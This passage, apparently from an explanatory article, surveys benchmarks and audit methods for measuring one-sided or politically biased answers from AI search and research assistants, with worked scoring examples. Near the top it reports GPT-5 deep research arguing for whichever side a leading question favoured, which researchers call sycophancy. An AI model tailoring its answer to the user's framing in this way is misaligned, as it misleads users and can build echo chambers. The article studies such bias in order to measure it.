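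The wording of the questions matters more. GPT-5 deep research argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we should not. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues regard this as sycophancy that could create echo chambers. But someone who asks for the reasons for a ban is arguably asking for one side, and OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage exempts such requests. Because the audit tested these products with leading questions, it can't show how often they would give a one-sided answer to the parent's more neutral question of whether schools should ban phones.

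The researchers compared some of the automated ratings with human ratings. The correlation was 0.72 for confidence, based on 100 answers, and 0.62 for whether a source supported a statement, based on 100 pairs of statements and sources. They report no correlation for the agreement and disagreement labels, although every rate of one-sidedness depends on those labels.

AI companies have since replaced the models behind these products, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the one-sidedness test on the 2026 versions. The closest recent work does not measure which sides the answers presented. DRBench Pro tested newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, for topic coverage. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) tested Google Search, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews with debate topics and politicians' names. On the political queries, the generative systems cited government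 sites less often than traditional search did, and more of their sources had questionable credibility ratings.

### Comparing an answer with a list of views

Some tests start with a list of views on each question and check how many of them appear in a text. The BERDS benchmark checks the retrieved documents, and other tests check the finished answer.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DebateQA*, collected 2,941 debatable questions. For each one they found three to five web pages from domains they considered authoritative, such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the distinct views from these pages and expanded each into a long explanation, and three people checked the results. To score an answer, a small language model reads it and calculates how probable each listed view would be as a restatement of it. The result is a perplexity, which is low when the text is probable. If the model gives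 every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives every token 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The score, called Perspective Diversity, is the sum:

Perspective Diversity = perplexity of view 1 + perplexity of view 2 + … + perplexity of view n

A lower viewpoint coverage score is better, despite the name. Suppose a question about phones has three listed views. An answer that explains two well and omits the third might score 4 + 4 + 20 = 28, while one that covers all three more briefly might score 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. The answer with the missing view then gets the better score. Because the score is a sum, questions with more listed views also tend to get higher totals, whatever the quality of the answer.

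The score still agreed well with human rankings. On 500 answers to 100 questions, the rank correlation was 0.825, compared with 0.706 when GPT-4o graded the answers. The list of views is a more serious limitation. On whether birth order affects personality, two of the three listed views are that it has no real effect on broad personality traits, and the third is that firstborns score higher on intelligence. An answer that gave only the first two would appear to cover two-thirds of the debate. Any position missing from the authoritative pages is also missing from the list, so an answer loses no marks for leaving it out.

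Xu and colleagues also checked whether answers acknowledged that the question was open to debate. An answer that said only "people disagree about phone bans" would pass this check, but the parent would not learn what anyone thinks. Most of the 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, did well on this check but varied widely in how fully they presented the views. The main tests involved no search. In separate tests, retrieved documents improved the commercial models' answers but did not help every model.

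OvertonBench takes its views from people instead of web pages. Its name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. As *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the test, people wrote their own opinions on 60 questions, and the benchmark groups those with similar opinions. A judge model then predicts, from 1 to 5, how well an answer represents each person. A group counts as covered if its average is above 4:

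coverage = groups with an average above 4 / all groups

If three groups average 4.6, 4.2 and 3.9, coverage is two-thirds. It would still be two-thirds if the third group averaged 1.2, although the answer would then have left out that group's view almost completely. The test uses one answer per question and has no search step, so it measures only what the writing model contributes.

Viewpoint coverage differs from neutrality because a model can sound neutral by saying little about anyone's view. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderately negative correlation between models' OvertonBench scores and their political neutrality.

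An answer can also score high on coverage by padding its list of views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that coverage has to be paired with validity, which requires that people actually support the views or regard them as defensible. If parents hold five views on phone bans, an answer that lists those five and 15 others has 100% coverage, even though nobody may hold the other 15. The survey also recommends checking who supplied the reference views and comparing automated judges' ratings with people's, especially on perspectives that may be unfamiliar to the judges.

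### Balance in a ranking

A developer can also test the search results before a model writes anything. Older measures compare one side's share of the first few documents with its share of the whole list, which requires a stance label for every document. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, replaced the labels with embeddings. For each question, they had GPT-3.5 write four articles for each side, then calculated the direction in which the articles' embeddings varied most. A document's position along this direction, called the polarisation axis, is its polarisation score, with one side at the positive end and the other at the negative end.

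Their bias measure, DUO, uses the variance of these scores, which is 0 when all the scores are equal and grows as they spread out. It calculates the variance of the first two documents, the first three and so on, and gives less weight to later positions:

weighted variance = V₂ / log₂ 2 + V₃ / log₂ 3 + … + Vₙ / log₂ n

DUO = (best possible − actual) / (best possible − worst possible)

Here Vᵢ is the variance among the first i documents, and "best" and "worst" refer to reorderings of the same list. Suppose two supporting documents score +1 and two opposing documents score −1. The weighted variance is 0 + 0.56 + 0.5 = 1.06 if both supporting documents come first, and 1 + 0.56 + 0.5 = 2.06 if the sides alternate. These are the lowest and highest possible totals for this list, so the first order gets a DUO of 1 (the worst score) and the second gets a DUO of 0 (the best).

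Because DUO compares a list only with itself, it measures the ranking separately from the collection but can't detect a missing side. If all four documents support a phone ban, two strongly (+0.9) and two mildly (+0.5), alternating the strong and mild ones also gives a DUO of 0. DUO is therefore of little use for the parent's selected set unless another check confirms that the set includes both sides.

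DUO has some support from human behaviour. Ziems and colleagues asked US adults for an opinion, showed them search results in the most or least biased order, and asked again. In the 118 sessions where people opened at least one article, their opinions shifted towards the side that the order favoured. When the researchers included everyone, there was no clear effect. In an audit of real web pages from October 2023, Google scored 0.63 and seven open search systems scored almost the same, between 0.64 and 0.67.

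### Scores based on embeddings

DUO depends on its axis separating the two sides, and how well it does so varies with the embedding model. Across 124 models, the axis put machine-written articles on the correct side 86% of the time on average, with a range of 73% to 95%. These figures are inflated because each question had only eight articles, and the researchers used whichever direction of the axis gave the higher accuracy for each question. Random assignment would score about 64% by the same method. Real web pages should also be harder to sort because they are less polarised.

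Off-topic documents can get extreme scores, so a relevance check has to come before scoring. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, if every arrow is scaled to length 1 and the axis runs from the head teacher's essay to the study that favours a ban, with 0 halfway between them, the study scores +0.26 and the essay −0.26. The review of phone batteries, which has nothing to do with schools, scores +1.00 and would look like the strongest argument for a ban.

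Other measures use the distance between embeddings to count views, which can also confuse opinion with wording or detail. In *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinions written by simulated people, giving those people more biographical detail slightly raised an embedding-based measure of diversity for most models. Human raters detected no gain, possibly because they were told not to count biographical detail as a new viewpoint. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey, suggests testing claims, arguments, framing and values separately. For the parent's question, five different arguments for a ban would then count as diverse in argument but not in stance.

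### The laboratories' own tests

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the results of its even-handedness test for 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The description of the set-up doesn't mention web search. One score measures whether a model helps both sides equally well. Another measures how often its answers acknowledge opposing views:

| Model | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledge opposing views |
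|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. The two columns differ so much because two equally one-sided answers can count as even-handed. Suppose one parent asks for an essay in favour of phone bans and another asks for one against them. If each gets three well-argued paragraphs, the model has treated them alike, but neither parent has read an objection. Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for persuasive essays, which the test includes, but a parent who is deciding what to think also needs to read objections, which the second column measures.

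Different graders gave broadly similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for opposing views. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic has continued this kind of testing, and its June 2026 system card has a section on political even-handedness.

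OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means unbiased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Asymmetric coverage, in which an answer emphasizes one viewpoint or leaves out others, was among the three most common kinds of bias. The test leaves out web search, so its scores don't measure whether ChatGPT selects one-sided sources.

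OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions, because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% across all responses could mean that 10% of the political ones were biased.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) adapts the paired method by using Anthropic's instructions for graders in several languages and subtracting the amount of hedging in the answer to one side from the amount in the answer to the other. It reports that models' neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. Averaged across topics, this difference has the same weakness as the averaged stance score, because extra hedging against one side on some topics can cancel extra hedging against the other side on others.

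Two answers will always differ somewhat, so a paired test also needs a baseline. *Poli-Bias* (2026) supplies one by comparing pairs of countries in international conflicts with control pairs. All seven models treated the main pairs less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points on the paper's bias scale. The instructions for graders in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) come closest to addressing selected evidence, because they list the choice of information as a form of bias, including the use of an opposing side's most extreme members as examples. A grader who sees only the two answers can notice when one has better evidence than the other, but not when both omit a good study.

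### Summaries and their sources

When a model summarises documents that everyone can inspect, researchers can compare the views in the summary with those in the sources. One way is to count how many of the sources' views appear at all. Another is to compare proportions, often with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical mixtures and 1 for two with nothing in common. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a mixture is spread:

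divergence = entropy of the average mixture − average of the two entropies

For a mixture with shares p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). Suppose the parent's assistant summarises all 20 documents, of which 70% support a ban, in ten arguments:

| Arguments for and against in the summary | Views covered | Divergence from the sources |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 100% | 0.03 |
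| 9 and 1 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 10 and 0 | 50% | 0.17 |

Coverage doesn't distinguish the first three summaries. Divergence does, but using it assumes that the sources' proportions are the right target, and it doesn't account for how far apart two views are. A summary that replaced mild support with strong support would have the same divergence as one that replaced it with opposition. The Wasserstein distance would be larger for the second summary.

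*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) used both measures to compare book reviews written by models with reviews written by people. The models were much better at covering the topics people discussed than the perspectives people took on them. Even so, GPT-4's topic coverage was at most 63%. The models were writing new reviews, not summarising existing ones, so the missing perspectives reflect their training and instructions rather than poor use of source documents.

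*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used embeddings to measure whether AI-written news summaries were more similar to left-leaning or right-leaning coverage of the same event. Versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT wrote summaries meant to be neutral of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. The researchers supplied the reports, so the models' choice of documents couldn't affect the result. But judging whether a summary shifted the balance also requires measuring the original report. For example, a summary with a similarity of 0.82 to the left's coverage and 0.80 to the right's looks slightly left-leaning. If the original report scored 0.84 and 0.80, the summary moved away from the left.

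### Separating selection faults from writing faults

On the open web, nobody hands the auditor the sources. Suppose the parent's assistant cites five articles and all of them support a ban. The system may have passed only supporting articles to the model, which is a selection fault. Or the model may have received opposing articles and ignored them, which is a writing fault. The answer and its citations look the same either way. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs a record of every document the search returned, including those the system rejected:

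| What the record shows | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|
| The search returned no opposing articles | Queries, source filters or the collection |
| The search returned opposing articles, but the system rejected them | Selection |
| The model received opposing articles, but the answer doesn't use them | Writing |

*Search Shapes Conclusions* proposes also recording each document's probability of selection. Suppose the parent's pool has 14 supporting documents, scored +1 each, and 6 opposing ones, scored −1 each, so its average stance is +0.4. An agent opens one document, with a 6% chance of selecting each supporting document and about a 2.7% chance of selecting each opposing one. Over many runs, the opened documents would average 0.84 − 0.16 = +0.68. The correction divides each opened document's stance by 20 times its chance of selection, so a supporting document counts as +0.83 and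 an opposing one as −1.88. The corrected average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, which matches the pool.

The full method combines this correction with predictions of every document's stance. In 216 runs of a public research agent, it reduced the average error in estimating the pool's stance from 0.57 to 0.23. The predictions alone had an error of 0.24, so the recorded probabilities added little in that test. The probabilities mattered more in a test on medical reviews, because the predictions alone did worse there than averaging the stances of the documents the agent had read.

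No correction can recover documents that the agent had no chance of opening, so the method can give only a range for the parent pool's average. If filters block six of the pool's 20 documents and the other 14 all support a ban, the average could be anywhere from +0.4 to +1.0. To calculate even that range, the auditor has to know that six documents are missing.

Estimating the pool's stance also doesn't show which of the agent's decisions caused a bias. To find out, the researchers replaced the agent's choice of documents with a random choice, and its decision about when to stop with a fixed ten rounds. They tested all four combinations in 4,800 runs. The effect of the agent's document choices on a given question was fairly consistent from run to run (a correlation of about 0.68), but the effect of its stopping decisions was not (about 0.10). A few repeated runs may therefore be enough to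 find a selection fault on a particular question, but finding a stopping fault would take many more.

An audit of a complete assistant could extend this approach to every stage. The researchers would record an ordinary run, then repeat it with one change at a time:

| Run | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Researchers write neutral queries | Sources, selection rule and writing model |
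| 3 | Researchers restore the blocked pages | Queries, selection rule and writing model |
| 4 | A stance quota picks the five documents | Queries, sources and writing model |
| 5 | Another model writes the answer | The five selected documents |

The difference between each run and the first would measure the effect of the stage changed in that run. Some runs should also combine changes, because a fault at one stage can hide a fault at another. Suppose the ordinary answers score +0.8, a quota alone lowers this to +0.5, and a different writing model alone lowers it to +0.7. These are drops of 0.3 and 0.1. If both changes together lower the score to +0.1, the drop is 0.7, perhaps because the second model makes good use of objections when the quota supplies them.

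Each question in the audit should have a neutral wording, one that leans for and one that leans against, to show how much of the one-sidedness DeepTRACE found came from leading questions. The researchers would check whether both sides appear in each answer and count the arguments on each side. People would label a sample of statements to test the automated labels. The audit would also need more questions than DeepTRACE had. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in one-sided answers from 55% to 45% would require about 390 questions per run, or fewer if answers to the same question tend to agree across runs.
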